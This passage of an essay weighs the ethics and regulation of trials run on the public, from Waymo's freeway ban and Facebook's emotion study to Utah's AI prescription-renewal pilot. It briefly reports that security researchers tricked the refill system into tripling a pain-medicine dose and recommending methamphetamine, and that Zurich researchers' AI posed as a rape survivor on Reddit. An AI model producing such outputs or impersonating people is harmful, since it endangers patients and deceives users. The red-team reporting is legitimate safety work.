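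That is a strong argument for letting the cars continue, but the evidence on deaths is weaker. American drivers have recently had a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so the national rate would produce only about three deaths over the distance Waymo analysed, too few for a precise comparison. Waymo's overall figure also combines many kinds of road and situation, and Waymo can be very safe in most of them while repeatedly failing in one.

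California found such a failure in November. Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred Waymo's cars from freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The bar applies to Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026).

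Waymo said that nobody was injured and no collision occurred in the construction closure. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second such interruption of 2026.

The DMV was right not to wait for an injury. People often work on foot inside a construction closure and depend on drivers to stay out, so a good overall safety record is little comfort to them if the cars keep driving in. The restriction was also narrow enough to leave the city service running. But the department was slower to tell the public, announcing the restriction on 17 November, six days after it took effect. Residents did not vote on it or need to, but road workers and other drivers had good reason to want to know sooner.

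### Whether a low average risk answers an objector

Suppose a resident objects to driverless cars even though they would reduce injuries in her district from 50 a year to nine. If her own risk also falls, she can't reasonably complain that officials are sacrificing her safety for other people's benefit, but she can still complain that nobody gave her a say. Fewer injuries would not resolve that complaint, but a fair public decision might, even if she disagreed with the outcome.

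Her case is much stronger if the trial lowers the average risk but raises hers. Uber's software responded badly to a woman pushing a bicycle outside a crossing. Similarly, a car could be safer for almost everyone but often fail to recognise people in wheelchairs. A wheelchair user would gain nothing from the reduction in other people's injuries, and she could hardly avoid every street the car might use. Before approving a trial, officials should therefore ask for results by type of bystander and situation, and should require a remedy if any group is worse off.

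Philosophers have not resolved how much worse off a trial may leave some people. *Does benefit justify research with children?* observes that ethical theories have said surprisingly little about exposing people to a risk of harm, though they have said a great deal about harming them. A government can still reduce the problem by refusing trials that add a serious risk for an identifiable group, even if those trials would reduce total injuries.

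A good average also can't justify starting a trial, because the operator has not yet collected the evidence. Officials can learn little about a new company's software from Waymo's 270 million miles. For early trials, the public has to rely on simulations, closed tracks, trained safety drivers, small fleets and the authority's willingness to stop the test.

### What makes approval legitimate, and who speaks for those exposed

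Steel argues that researchers who follow the laws of a democratic state already have the community's permission. Some groups have less political power than others, but this is also true of decisions about housing, taxes and traffic. If every such inequality invalidated the state's authority, no real government could regulate anything. Steel makes an exception for states that are plainly indifferent or abusive towards a group, and he accepts that direct consultation can improve a decision that is already legitimate.

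This is a persuasive account of who may decide, but it sets a low standard for the decision itself. Arizona's elected governor allowed Uber's tests there, and the state had not even required a risk management plan. Approval on behalf of bystanders is worth much more if the authority has examined the evidence and published its reasons. Otherwise the public, through its representatives, has given a kind of permission for a risk that nobody in government has assessed.

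Steel quotes David Buchanan, who argues that communities should have a collective right to choose whether to take part in research. But it is hard to say which community should have that right. Residents of central San Francisco would bear much of the risk of a driverless taxi trial there. But commuters use the same streets, and a blind resident might value a taxi she could take at any hour without relying on a driver. People in other cities would benefit from what the trial revealed. If each neighbourhood had a veto, the best organised ones might use it, and the company would then concentrate its tests where residents had less influence.

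A city could still have real power without a veto. The state could let it set conditions near schools and fire stations, receive incident reports and demand a prompt review if they showed a dangerous pattern. These powers would suit local officials, who know which junctions are confusing and where fire engines need to turn. The state would keep the final decision but would have to give reasons whenever it rejected the city's advice.

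Consultation also has to reach the pedestrians most likely to encounter the cars. Herzberg was homeless when she died. Someone in her position is unlikely to read a federal notice or spend an afternoon at a hearing, even if she crosses the test route every night. To hear from people like her, officials would have to visit shelters, bus stations and night-time workplaces before approving the trial.

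## The case against special consent, and the dispute over online A/B experiments

Some supporters of exempted trials think operators owe people nothing beyond what ordinary law requires. Businesses often change their products without knowing how the changes will affect customers, and nobody expects them to get consent first. If a change misleads or injures someone, the law on fraud, product safety and negligence applies. An operator that tells the state it is running a trial has been more open than most companies, so giving it extra duties for that reason seems perverse.

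The best-developed arguments for this view come from a dispute over online A/B tests. In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. Website operators run such tests constantly, but the tests drew little attention outside the industry until Facebook published the results of one in 2014.

### The Facebook emotion experiment

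For one week in January 2012, Facebook tested whether emotions spread through its News Feed, the list of friends' posts that people see when they open the site. An algorithm already chose which posts to show, because friends usually write more than one person can read. Facebook altered that choice for 689,003 people. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

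Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. The feed then showed some users fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. Each time a user opened the feed, each post of that kind had a chance of between 10 and 90 per cent of being left out, depending on the user. The posts stayed on the friends' own pages, and the experiment did not affect private messages.

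Facebook hid a similar share of posts at random in two control groups. It needed two because 46.8 per cent of posts contained positive words and 22.4 per cent contained negative ones, so hiding a tenth of the positive posts removed about twice as much from the feed as hiding a tenth of the negative ones. Each of the four groups included about 155,000 people who posted something that week.

The effects were real but tiny. People who saw fewer positive posts used about ten fewer positive words and four more negative words in every ten thousand they wrote. Those who saw fewer negative posts used seven fewer negative words and six more positive ones in every ten thousand. The differences ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock argued that even the smallest effect mattered on a site of Facebook's size,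 where it would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

The study could not show whether it had hurt anyone. Word counts are a rough measure of mood, and a tiny average effect could reflect a serious effect on a few people who were already depressed and none on almost everybody else.

Kramer, Guillory and Hancock wrote that users had accepted Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts, "constituting informed consent for this research". It is hard to see how, since users did not know that the study existed and so could not weigh its risks or decline to join. The policy in force at the time did not mention research, according to *In re: Facebook (Psychological Study)*, a case page by the American privacy group EPIC. Facebook added research to the policy's list of uses four months after the experiment.

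### Who reviewed the Facebook study

Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Guillory was a graduate student there, at the time of the experiment. Cornell's ethics board decided it did not need to review the project, because Facebook had run the experiment independently and Hancock had seen only the results. But the published paper credits all three authors with designing the research. The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014), a post on the law professor James Grimmelmann's blog, presents both accounts. It also quotes the psychologist who edited the paper for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). She had worried about the ethics but believed, from what the authors told her, that Cornell's board had approved the study.

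VentureBeat reported that the bioethicist Michelle Meyer agreed with Cornell that federal policy did not require the university's ethics board to review the study. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule. Each institution could therefore give a lawful reason for not seeking review, and no ethics board examined the plan before Facebook carried it out.

PNAS, which requires its authors to follow the Common Rule, then published a rare expression of concern. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, editor-in-chief Verma wrote that Facebook's practices may have been "not fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent", but defended the decision to publish. According to *Emotional Contagion*, part of the social research textbook Bit by Bit, the public outrage had focused on the same two problems: people had agreed to nothing beyond the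 terms of service, and no outsider had meaningfully reviewed the study.

EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, that Facebook had deceived its users by not telling them about behavioural testing or sharing data with university researchers. Relying on ordinary law in this way has a weakness, because a claim of deception depends on what a company has said or left out. The company can protect itself by adding a word such as "research" to terms that few people will read closely.

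In October 2014 Facebook announced closer internal review of research on sensitive subjects, such as emotions. It did not promise to ask users for consent or to let an independent board decide.

### OkCupid's false match scores

The dating site OkCupid responded to the outcry by publicising its own experiments. In *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, its co-founder Rudder (2014) told readers that every site they visited was constantly experimenting on them, adding that this is "how websites work".

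OkCupid gives each pair of users a percentage that is supposed to predict how well they will get on. The company worried that the score might work only because people believed it, so it told some pairs with a true score of 30 per cent that their score was 90 per cent. These users sent more first messages and were more likely to exchange at least four messages, which was OkCupid's measure of a real conversation. The company also told some good matches that they were bad matches. Afterwards, it told the users their correct scores.

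The question was sensible, since a dating site that charges for an algorithm ought to know whether the algorithm does anything. But OkCupid told its customers something about each other that it knew was false, whereas Facebook had changed which genuine posts people saw. Some OkCupid customers may have spent evenings with people they would otherwise have ignored. Others may have passed over someone they would have liked, and a later correction is a poor remedy for them.

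People who want to rely on ordinary law could reasonably say that this case supports them. Consumer law in most countries already forbids businesses to mislead customers about what they are buying, and it makes no exception for experiments. If OkCupid's test was wrong, it was because the company lied, and a rule about experiments would add little.

### Meyer's "A/B illusion"

In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, Meyer (2015) defended testing more broadly. She argued that people commit "a kind of moral-cognitive mistake", which she called the A/B illusion, when they find it more suspicious to assign customers at random to one of two versions than to give everybody one version without testing it.

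Her main example is a chief executive whose company adds money to its workers' retirement savings. Some workers don't save enough to get the full contribution. The chief executive suspects that they would save more if the annual letter told them what colleagues their age were saving. She could add this information to everyone's letter, but if savings then rose, she would not know whether the letter was the reason. The information might even discourage people who were already behind. To find out, she would have to send the new letter to a random half of the workers and the old letter to the rest. She could not explain this in advance, because workers who knew about the comparison might change their behaviour.

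Meyer argues that if it would be acceptable to send everyone the old letter or to send everyone the new one, it should be acceptable to send each letter to half the workers. Every worker receives a letter that the chief executive could have sent anyway. Workers have not consented to the unknown effects of the old letter either. The test only adds the chance of finding out which letter helps them.

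But many managers fear that workers will be outraged when they learn about the test, as Meyer and the psychologist Christopher Chabris wrote in a *New York Times* article. So the managers follow their intuition and give everyone the same thing. This leaves workers with the same uncertainty as the test would, without anyone learning from it.

In response to critics, Meyer (2015) spelled out the strict limits of her defence in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*. The test must be low-risk and must examine how a company's practice affects the people subject to it. Asking for consent must prevent valid results, not merely be inconvenient. She also wants people with no stake in a study to review it beforehand, and the researchers to tell the subjects about it afterwards. She had already said that the Facebook and Cornell researchers should have done both. A company that ignores an important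 result may have to publish it so that customers can decide for themselves.

Ryan Calo, a law professor, wanted companies to set up review boards for tests on consumers. He objected that companies sometimes experiment to get more money out of their customers. Meyer replied that her argument did not cover such experiments, and that companies should not be the only judges of what counts as low risk.

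So Meyer's argument counts against requiring consent for every test, but it gives little support to the stronger view that operators have no special duties. That view leaves out the conditions about review and disclosure that she thinks make a secret test acceptable.

### Do people really object to experiments?

Meyer's account predicts that people will approve of two policies and still object to a comparison between them. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) tested this in 16 studies with 5,873 participants, reported in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*.

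The first study described a hospital director who wanted to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of the standard safety precautions. Some participants read that the director had the precautions printed on every doctor's badge, and others that the director put up posters in the treatment rooms. Others read that the director ran an experiment, randomly assigning patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster. Participants rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The average rating was 3.93 for the badge, 4.35 for the poster and 2.74 for the experiment. Doctors and other health workers showed much the same pattern, and scientific education made almost no difference.

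Participants' explanations suggest that they held experiments and uniform policies to different standards. In the four studies whose comments the researchers classified, 18 per cent of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1 per cent of those who read about a uniform policy made this complaint, although the director had not asked anyone in that case either. About a quarter of those who read about an experiment objected to "playing with lives", treating people as guinea pigs or experimenting in general.

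The effect also appeared in six of the seven scenarios outside hospitals, one of which was about the design of self-driving cars. The table shows what percentage of participants rated each decision inappropriate. The last column, which adds up the objections to the two policies, is relevant to the dispute that followed.

| Scenario | Objected to policy A | Objected to policy B | Objected to the A/B test | A and B added together |
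|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer genetic testing | 15.5 | 8.8 | 21.2 | 24.3 |
| Self-driving cars | 11.5 | 19.0 | 28.0 | 30.5 |
| Retirement plans | 19.4 | 19.4 | 36.8 | 38.8 |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4 | 9.9 | 16.7 | 19.3 |
| Relieving poverty | 24.0 | 10.7 | 35.0 | 34.7 |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1 | 27.8 | 31.7 | 39.9 |
| Basic income | 20.6 | 18.9 | 21.9 | 39.5 |

### The contrary finding

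*Critical Condition* (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2019) reports six studies that support the opposite conclusion. When participants accepted all the policies in a corporate experiment, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and a lack of consent. When they rejected one of the policies, they rejected the experiment too, but less strongly than they rejected the policy alone.

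In Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, Simonsohn gives the example of an employer that wants its staff to go to the gym. People don't mind if the employer tests a small payment for going, but they object if it tests a fine for staying away, because they dislike the fine itself. He thinks people were angry with Facebook because it made their feeds sadder, and that they would have been angrier if it had done so to everybody.

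The same team also thought Meyer and colleagues had misread their own data. In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) explain the problem with two desserts, one containing dairy and the other peanuts. If 30 per cent of people can't eat dairy and a different 30 per cent can't eat peanuts, each dessert is unacceptable to 30 per cent. But an experiment that gives each person one of the two at random is unacceptable to 60 per cent, even if none of them object to experiments.

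The table shows how well this could explain the results. In most scenarios, the objections to the test come close to the objections to the two policies combined, and they never clearly exceed them. This comparison favors the critics, because the last column counts people twice if they objected to both policies, as some probably did. Dietvorst and colleagues allowed for that by estimating how closely people's ratings of the two policies were related. They calculated an average rating of 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for people's less preferred policy. Meyer's team did not accept that this corrected an error in its analysis.

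The critics objected to the hospital scenario for a different reason. A director who puts up posters may not have thought of badges, but one who runs the experiment knows about both and withholds one from each patient, though there is no obvious reason not to use both. Participants could reasonably dislike that.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, answered with five new studies, in which each of 1,955 people rated both policies and the test. In four of the five scenarios, the test still scored lower than the policy that each person liked less. Across all five, 24 per cent of participants objected to the test without objecting to either policy, which the dessert example can't explain. But opinion was split, with 44 per cent ranking the test as the worst of the three options and 37 per cent ranking it as the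 best.

Self-driving cars were the exception. In that scenario, the test scored higher than people's less preferred policy, and 42 per cent thought it was the best option. Heck and colleagues could not explain why. The result does not show that the public is happy to be part of driverless car trials, because participants were judging a choice between two designs, not whether the cars should be on the road at all.

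### Later studies and real decisions

Later research has not ended the disagreement. A team including Christian Elbæk of Aarhus University repeated one of the original studies and got the same result, but found no general aversion in six variations with different wording and more ways to respond. Elbæk called the original studies "far too narrow for a generalised claim", according to Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the team had changed too many details at once to tell which ones mattered. Vogt, Heck and colleagues (2023) studied medical and public health trials in *Experiment aversion among clinicians and the public*. They found that between 28 and 57 per cent of participants showed aversion to the trial, depending on the scenario and the group. Between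 6 and 35 per cent preferred the trial to both alternatives.

In a German study, *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025) asked people about ways to run a programme that helps low-income households replace inefficient refrigerators. When one group was asked which way was morally most appropriate, 39 per cent chose an experiment. When a second group was asked what they would do if they were in charge, 61 per cent chose it. A third group of 500 people knew that one participant's choice would actually decide how 200 households were treated, and 72 per cent of them chose the experiment. So did 67 per cent of 75 policymakers and welfare practitioners.

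These results suggest that many people have moral doubts about experiments but think the knowledge gained justifies running them. They are less useful as evidence about consent. The people who chose the experiment did not belong to the households, and most people's willingness to enrol others does not show that those others would agree to join. Some of the people choosing could also expect to earn money by predicting the results, which gave them a personal reason to want good data.

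The surveys count against the argument that trials need special consent because they make people uncomfortable. If much of the discomfort comes from the word "experiment", or from dislike of one of the policies being tested, it does not prove that the operator has wronged anyone.

### Why a consent rule could discourage testing

The practical case against special consent follows from Meyer's comparison. Suppose two companies have each written a new version of an AI budgeting coach. The first gives the new version to all of its customers at once. The second gives it to half of them, compares the two groups' debts after three months and withdraws it if the customers using it are worse off. If the law requires consent only for experiments, the second company, though more careful, has to explain its experiment to customers, loses some of them and perhaps spoils its data. The first company avoids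 these problems, even though it exposes twice as large a share of its customers to a possible mistake and may never discover it.

A law like that would reward companies for not finding out what their products do. Europe's rules on hiring tools are already an example. Until December 2027, a developer can sell a finished tool without job applicants' consent but must get their consent for a formal real-world test. Supporters of the ordinary-law view conclude that the law should focus on harm and deception, whether or not a company was running an experiment. Both budgeting companies would then be liable if they misled customers or carelessly caused them losses.

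The argument is a convincing criticism of rules that apply only to tests, but a legislature could remove the unfairness by protecting the careless company's customers better. Meyer cites Tom Beauchamp, who drafted the Belmont Report and came to think that its distinction between research and ordinary practice had overprotected research subjects and underprotected patients. His complaint is as much a reason to protect patients more as it is to protect subjects less.

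### Where the comparison with exempted trials breaks down

Meyer assumes that the company is free to impose either of two options on everybody. That is true of the retirement letters, but usually not of an exempted trial. Without the exemption, Doctronic could not lawfully have let its AI system renew prescriptions for every patient in Utah, so a trial with 500 patients can't be defended as milder than something the company could have done anyway. Meyer herself excludes new drugs and medical devices, which society has decided companies must test on small groups before general release.

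The findings of Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn lead to a similar conclusion. If people judge an experiment by its least acceptable part, an exempted trial has to be judged by the product that the suspended rule was meant to keep off the market. Calling the trial an experiment does not change how acceptable that product is.

The case for extra duties depends partly on which rule the state has suspended. Suppose the law requires banks to send certain notices on paper, and the state exempts one bank so that an AI system can explain them by telephone. If customers can still get the paper copy, they lose very little, and the trial is much like the comparison of the two letters. The case is much stronger when the suspended rule kept unqualified people from giving medical or legal advice.

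The argument that ordinary law should govern these trials also faces a difficulty, because an exemption removes part of that law. Users who keep the right to sue still lose the protection of the suspended rule, so they are not covered by "the same law as everyone else". To make that claim true, the state would have to replace the missing protection with something of similar value, such as close supervision or guaranteed compensation.

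Secrecy is also harder to justify. The chief executive in Meyer's example could not announce her test without changing the workers' behaviour. But telling patients that the AI system renewing their prescriptions is on trial does not change whether it correctly judges a medicine to be safe for them. The notice may affect who signs up, but that does not meet Meyer's condition that consent must be incompatible with valid results.

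Finally, many exempted trials have no comparison group. If a company offers an AI service to everyone who wants it and counts the complaints, it may not learn whether people would have done better without the service. Such a trial is closer to the untested launch that Meyer criticises than to the experiment she defends. If a regulator waives consent because a trial will produce knowledge, it should at least make sure the trial is designed to do so.

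### Koko's AI-assisted support messages

Two later cases tested the ordinary-law view on AI systems that no licensing rule restricted. Koko was a non-profit online service where people in distress could exchange short, anonymous messages of support. In January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, had helped write about 30,000 messages to some 4,000 people. The person offering support could ask the model for a draft, then edit it or send it unchanged.

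Morris reported that recipients rated these messages significantly higher than messages people had written alone, and that response times fell by half. Koko still withdrew the feature quickly. Morris wrote that "it didn't work" once people learned a machine had helped, because simulated empathy felt empty.

Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived vulnerable people. Morris replied that the feature was optional and that everyone had known about it while it was live. But the choice was mainly up to the people writing the messages, and recipients who did not want the machine's help could only skip the message. Koko had not asked an ethics board to review the test, which Morris regarded as exempt from the rules on informed consent.

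Koko's best defence is Meyer's: the service could lawfully have introduced the feature for everybody, and trying it briefly and then withdrawing it was more responsible than leaving it in place. But the defence is weaker for people in distress, because the risk may not be low. Clumsy wording that is annoying in a message about money could be dangerous to someone thinking about suicide.

The episode also raises a problem with data from hidden tests. If people value a message less once they know software helped write it, ratings from people who don't know will overstate how well an honest service would work. A hidden test can then measure only a product that the company could not sell openly. Telling users about the AI may therefore improve the evidence from trials of AI companions, advisers and therapists.

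### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich had a better scientific reason for secrecy. They wanted to find out how well AI could change people's minds in a real discussion, where a propagandist would be unlikely to disclose that AI wrote the arguments. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members. Users post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind.

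The researchers compared three kinds of comment. One responded only to the post. Another also used the author's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by a second AI model from the author's previous posts. The third came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. Personal details helped only slightly.

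In some disturbing comments, the AI posed as a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers had also falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. They said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure none was harmful.

A university ethics committee that looked at the project in advance warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, but the committee's advice was not binding. The moderators also said the researchers had begun using personal details without consulting the committee again.

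The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it was over. The moderators complained to the university and informed the forum's members in April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review. The researchers decided not to publish.

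This experiment fails nearly all of Meyer's conditions. The researchers had no ongoing relationship with the forum's members and were not trying to improve a service for them. They also could not have argued that they would have been free to use false personas on everyone. As Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn would predict, people would object to a machine that pretends to be a rape survivor whether or not anyone was measuring its success.

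Governments and platforms still need to know how persuasive hidden AI can be. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied the same question using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without posting there. That method can show whether readers find an AI argument more persuasive than a human one, but not how members respond when they think they are talking to another person. Researchers could come closer to measuring this by recruiting volunteers who agree beforehand to join discussions where some contributors may be AI systems. The volunteers might be more suspicious than usual, but they would have had a chance to refuse.

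In May 2025 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the company would use outside services to check that some users were human, while trying to preserve their anonymity. Better checks would make it harder for outsiders to repeat the Zurich experiment, but would not restrict the tests that Reddit or any other platform runs on its own users.

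## Utah's AI prescription pilot as a test of the positions

Utah has published its contract with Doctronic, its correspondence with critics and some early results, so the pilot is a good case for working out what the four positions would mean in practice. Much of the dispute is about a later stage, in which doctors no longer check each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. The pilot had not reached that stage seven months after its launch.

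### What Utah agreed not to enforce

The state's promise protects some doctors as well as Doctronic. A doctor who puts their name to a prescription without making the decision ordinarily risks discipline. Under the agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the licensing division will not act against a doctor who works for Doctronic merely for being the named prescriber, as long as the doctor doesn't deal directly with the patient or another provider. If the AI system follows the protocol and still renews a medicine wrongly, the division will not pursue the company for unlicensed practice or the named doctor for unprofessional conduct.

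In return, Doctronic agreed not to sell patients' data or use it for advertising, even with the names removed. It also needs the office's written approval to mention the agreement in its advertising, which makes it harder for the company to present the state's permission as an endorsement.

The agreement's first term ended on 24 October 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an essay by Azra Bihorac, described the service as open in November, so the office has presumably extended the agreement.

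### How a renewal works

Suppose a man takes apixaban, a blood thinner, to prevent a stroke from his irregular heartbeat, and he has no refills left. He opens Doctronic's website, confirms that he is in Utah, and proves his identity with a selfie and photo ID, as Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes. He photographs his pill bottle or an old label. The system checks that the name is his and looks him up in Surescripts, a database of filled prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends his case to a Utah-licensed doctor.

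Otherwise the system questions him much as a doctor might, asking why he takes the medicine, whether it is working, and whether he has had side effects, new illnesses or recent blood tests. It also checks his allergies and looks for dangerous combinations with his other medicines. If a renewal fits the clinical guidelines, the prescription goes to his pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system. The pharmacist can refer the prescription to a Doctronic doctor, and the man can ask for a doctor at any point. He pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic, and one of Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that the process almost always takes less than 30 minutes.

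The signed list has 192 drugs, including contraceptives and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It excludes controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers. Alan Smith, the doctor who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, objects to the blood thinners on the list. He told the Associated Press that they can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer or another condition that causes internal bleeding (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The man in the example might not think a few weeks of stomach ache are worth mentioning when he renews a heart medicine.

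A human doctor could miss the ulcer too, especially one who approves the refill without speaking to him. Doctronic notes in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions this way. The system may therefore ask more questions than a busy clinic does, but it still depends on the patient to recognise and report what has changed.

### When a doctor checks the decision

The signed protocol reduces the doctors' role in three phases.

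| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of the cases referred to doctors |

These phases carry very different risks for the man with the heart condition. In Phase One, a doctor can stop a bad renewal before he collects the tablets. In Phase Two, the doctor may discover the mistake after he has started taking them. In Phase Three, a doctor probably won't see his case unless the system refers it, or he or the pharmacist asks for a doctor.

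Published accounts disagree about how many renewals are checked. Fortune and Nonalgorithmic report that the first 250 renewals are counted separately for each category of medicine. The list has nine drug classes, so doctors could check as many as 2,250 renewals in advance. The office's director may amend the protocol in writing, and counting by class would be a worthwhile amendment. If most of the first 250 patients wanted blood pressure tablets, their cases would provide little evidence of how the system handles blood thinners. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a weaker Phase Two, in which the company checks only 10 per cent of cases.

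The protocol also lists the rates that Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no minimum rate for moving to the next phase. Doctronic and the state must therefore use their own judgement to decide whether to reduce the doctors' role.

### What patients are told and what they agree to

The notice that the contract requires mentions neither the suspended licensing rule nor the medical risks. But the contract also obliges Doctronic to follow an attached protocol, under which patients "will receive notice of the program" and "will consent to participate".

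The agreement requires some form of consent, but it does not define what patients must know before consenting, and no ethics board has to approve the wording. "Notice of the program" could mean a clear account of the trial and its dangers or a sentence with a link. Doctronic may tell patients more than the contract requires, so how well informed they are depends largely on what it chooses to show them on the screen.

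The contract also doesn't require Doctronic to tell patients which phase the pilot has reached. This is a serious omission, because patients can rely on a doctor's check in Phase One but not in Phase Two. Many people return for a second or third prescription, according to Fierce Healthcare. Patients who consented when a doctor was checking everything should have to consent again once that changes.

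Public Citizen's *Utah Pilot Program for Medication Renewals with AI Perverts Medical Practice* also complains, on a related point, that the programme's description blurs the difference between an assessment by "medical-grade AI with evidence-based protocols" and a review by a human doctor. Doctronic invites some confusion by calling itself an "AI doctor" in its *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026). The required statement that the patient is dealing with generative AI helps, but it leaves unclear whether a human will look at the answer.

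### The medical board's call for suspension

In a letter dated 20 April 2026 and signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The signatories wrote that every refill requires a clinical decision about the dose, side effects, interactions and continued benefit, and that patients who keep renewing without one may spend months or years on the wrong treatment. They also complained that the state had told them about the pilot only after it was live.

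The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office wrote that the pilot was in Phase One, so a doctor was approving every renewal. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. They also said the board's role was advisory and invited it to examine the data.

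This was a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but it won't apply in Phase Two, when the state medical board's clinical objections will matter most. It also didn't explain why the board heard about the pilot so late. Doctronic's proposal had described the pilot as a chance for the board to learn and had promised to share the results with it, so it would have been easy to ask for the board's opinion as well.

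The medical board is not neutral, since its members belong to professions whose exclusive right to prescribe is at stake. But Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that the pilot was overseen by a board of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor. The state has since set up a joint working group with the medical board, according to Fierce Healthcare, and a State of Utah slide presentation lists clinicians and researchers on a new health care advisory group.

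Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports another reason for critics' concern. Security researchers had tricked the system behind the refill service into spreading vaccine conspiracy theories, tripling a patient's dose of pain medicine and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment. The state replied in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely and prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. That is reasonable for typical users, but doctors also have to deal with the kind of patient who wants a drug badly enough to deceive the system.

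### Medical records the system may not see

Surescripts can show that the man collected apixaban in June. It can't reliably show that a blood test in August found failing kidneys, or that a hospital told him to stop. Jaiswal and colleagues made this objection in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026, writing that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" (quoted by Nonalgorithmic). They found nothing in the public materials showing that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes.

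The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had considered the problem in May, in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It rejected the option of limiting AI renewals to patients whose medical records Doctronic could retrieve or who agreed to a free video appointment, because this would exclude some of the people the pilot might help most. By one estimate in the memo, about 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The office also observed that ordinary renewals are often made with little information. Clinicians covering for colleagues work through queues of requests, and Utah pharmacists may supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission.

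It chose a softer rule. Doctronic would recommend that patients share their records or book the free appointment, and would ask those who declined both to explain why. Patients who refused could still use the service.

In the memo, the office conceded that a patient's history is most informative in managing long-term illness, and that a pharmacist or emergency doctor sees the patient in person. Its main argument for the softer rule, that the list already excluded the drugs for which records matter most, is weak. Later in the same memo, it called for current laboratory results before any renewal of three drugs that prevent clots, including apixaban, and for a blood test soon after the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. It also wanted to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, from the list. Nonalgorithmic names two more drugs on the list that need blood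 tests to be used safely: levothyroxine, for the thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure.

A more consistent rule would require recent results for every drug that needs monitoring and encourage patients to share records for the rest. The state has moved partly in this direction. Its slides list changes to the pilot that include better access to records, clearer procedures for certain drugs and the removal of one drug.

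If patients may still decline to share their records, they need to know what they lose by declining. The question "Would you like to connect your health record?" sounds like an offer to save time. Telling the man "Without your record, we can't see your blood tests" would give him a reason to say yes.

### The right to sue and a $200 limit

The agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, but Doctronic's terms of service tried to restrict them. When the state's AI office reviewed the terms for its May memo, it found a statement that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also denied that the service created a doctor–patient relationship and limited damages on each claim to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. At $4 a renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the limit above $200.

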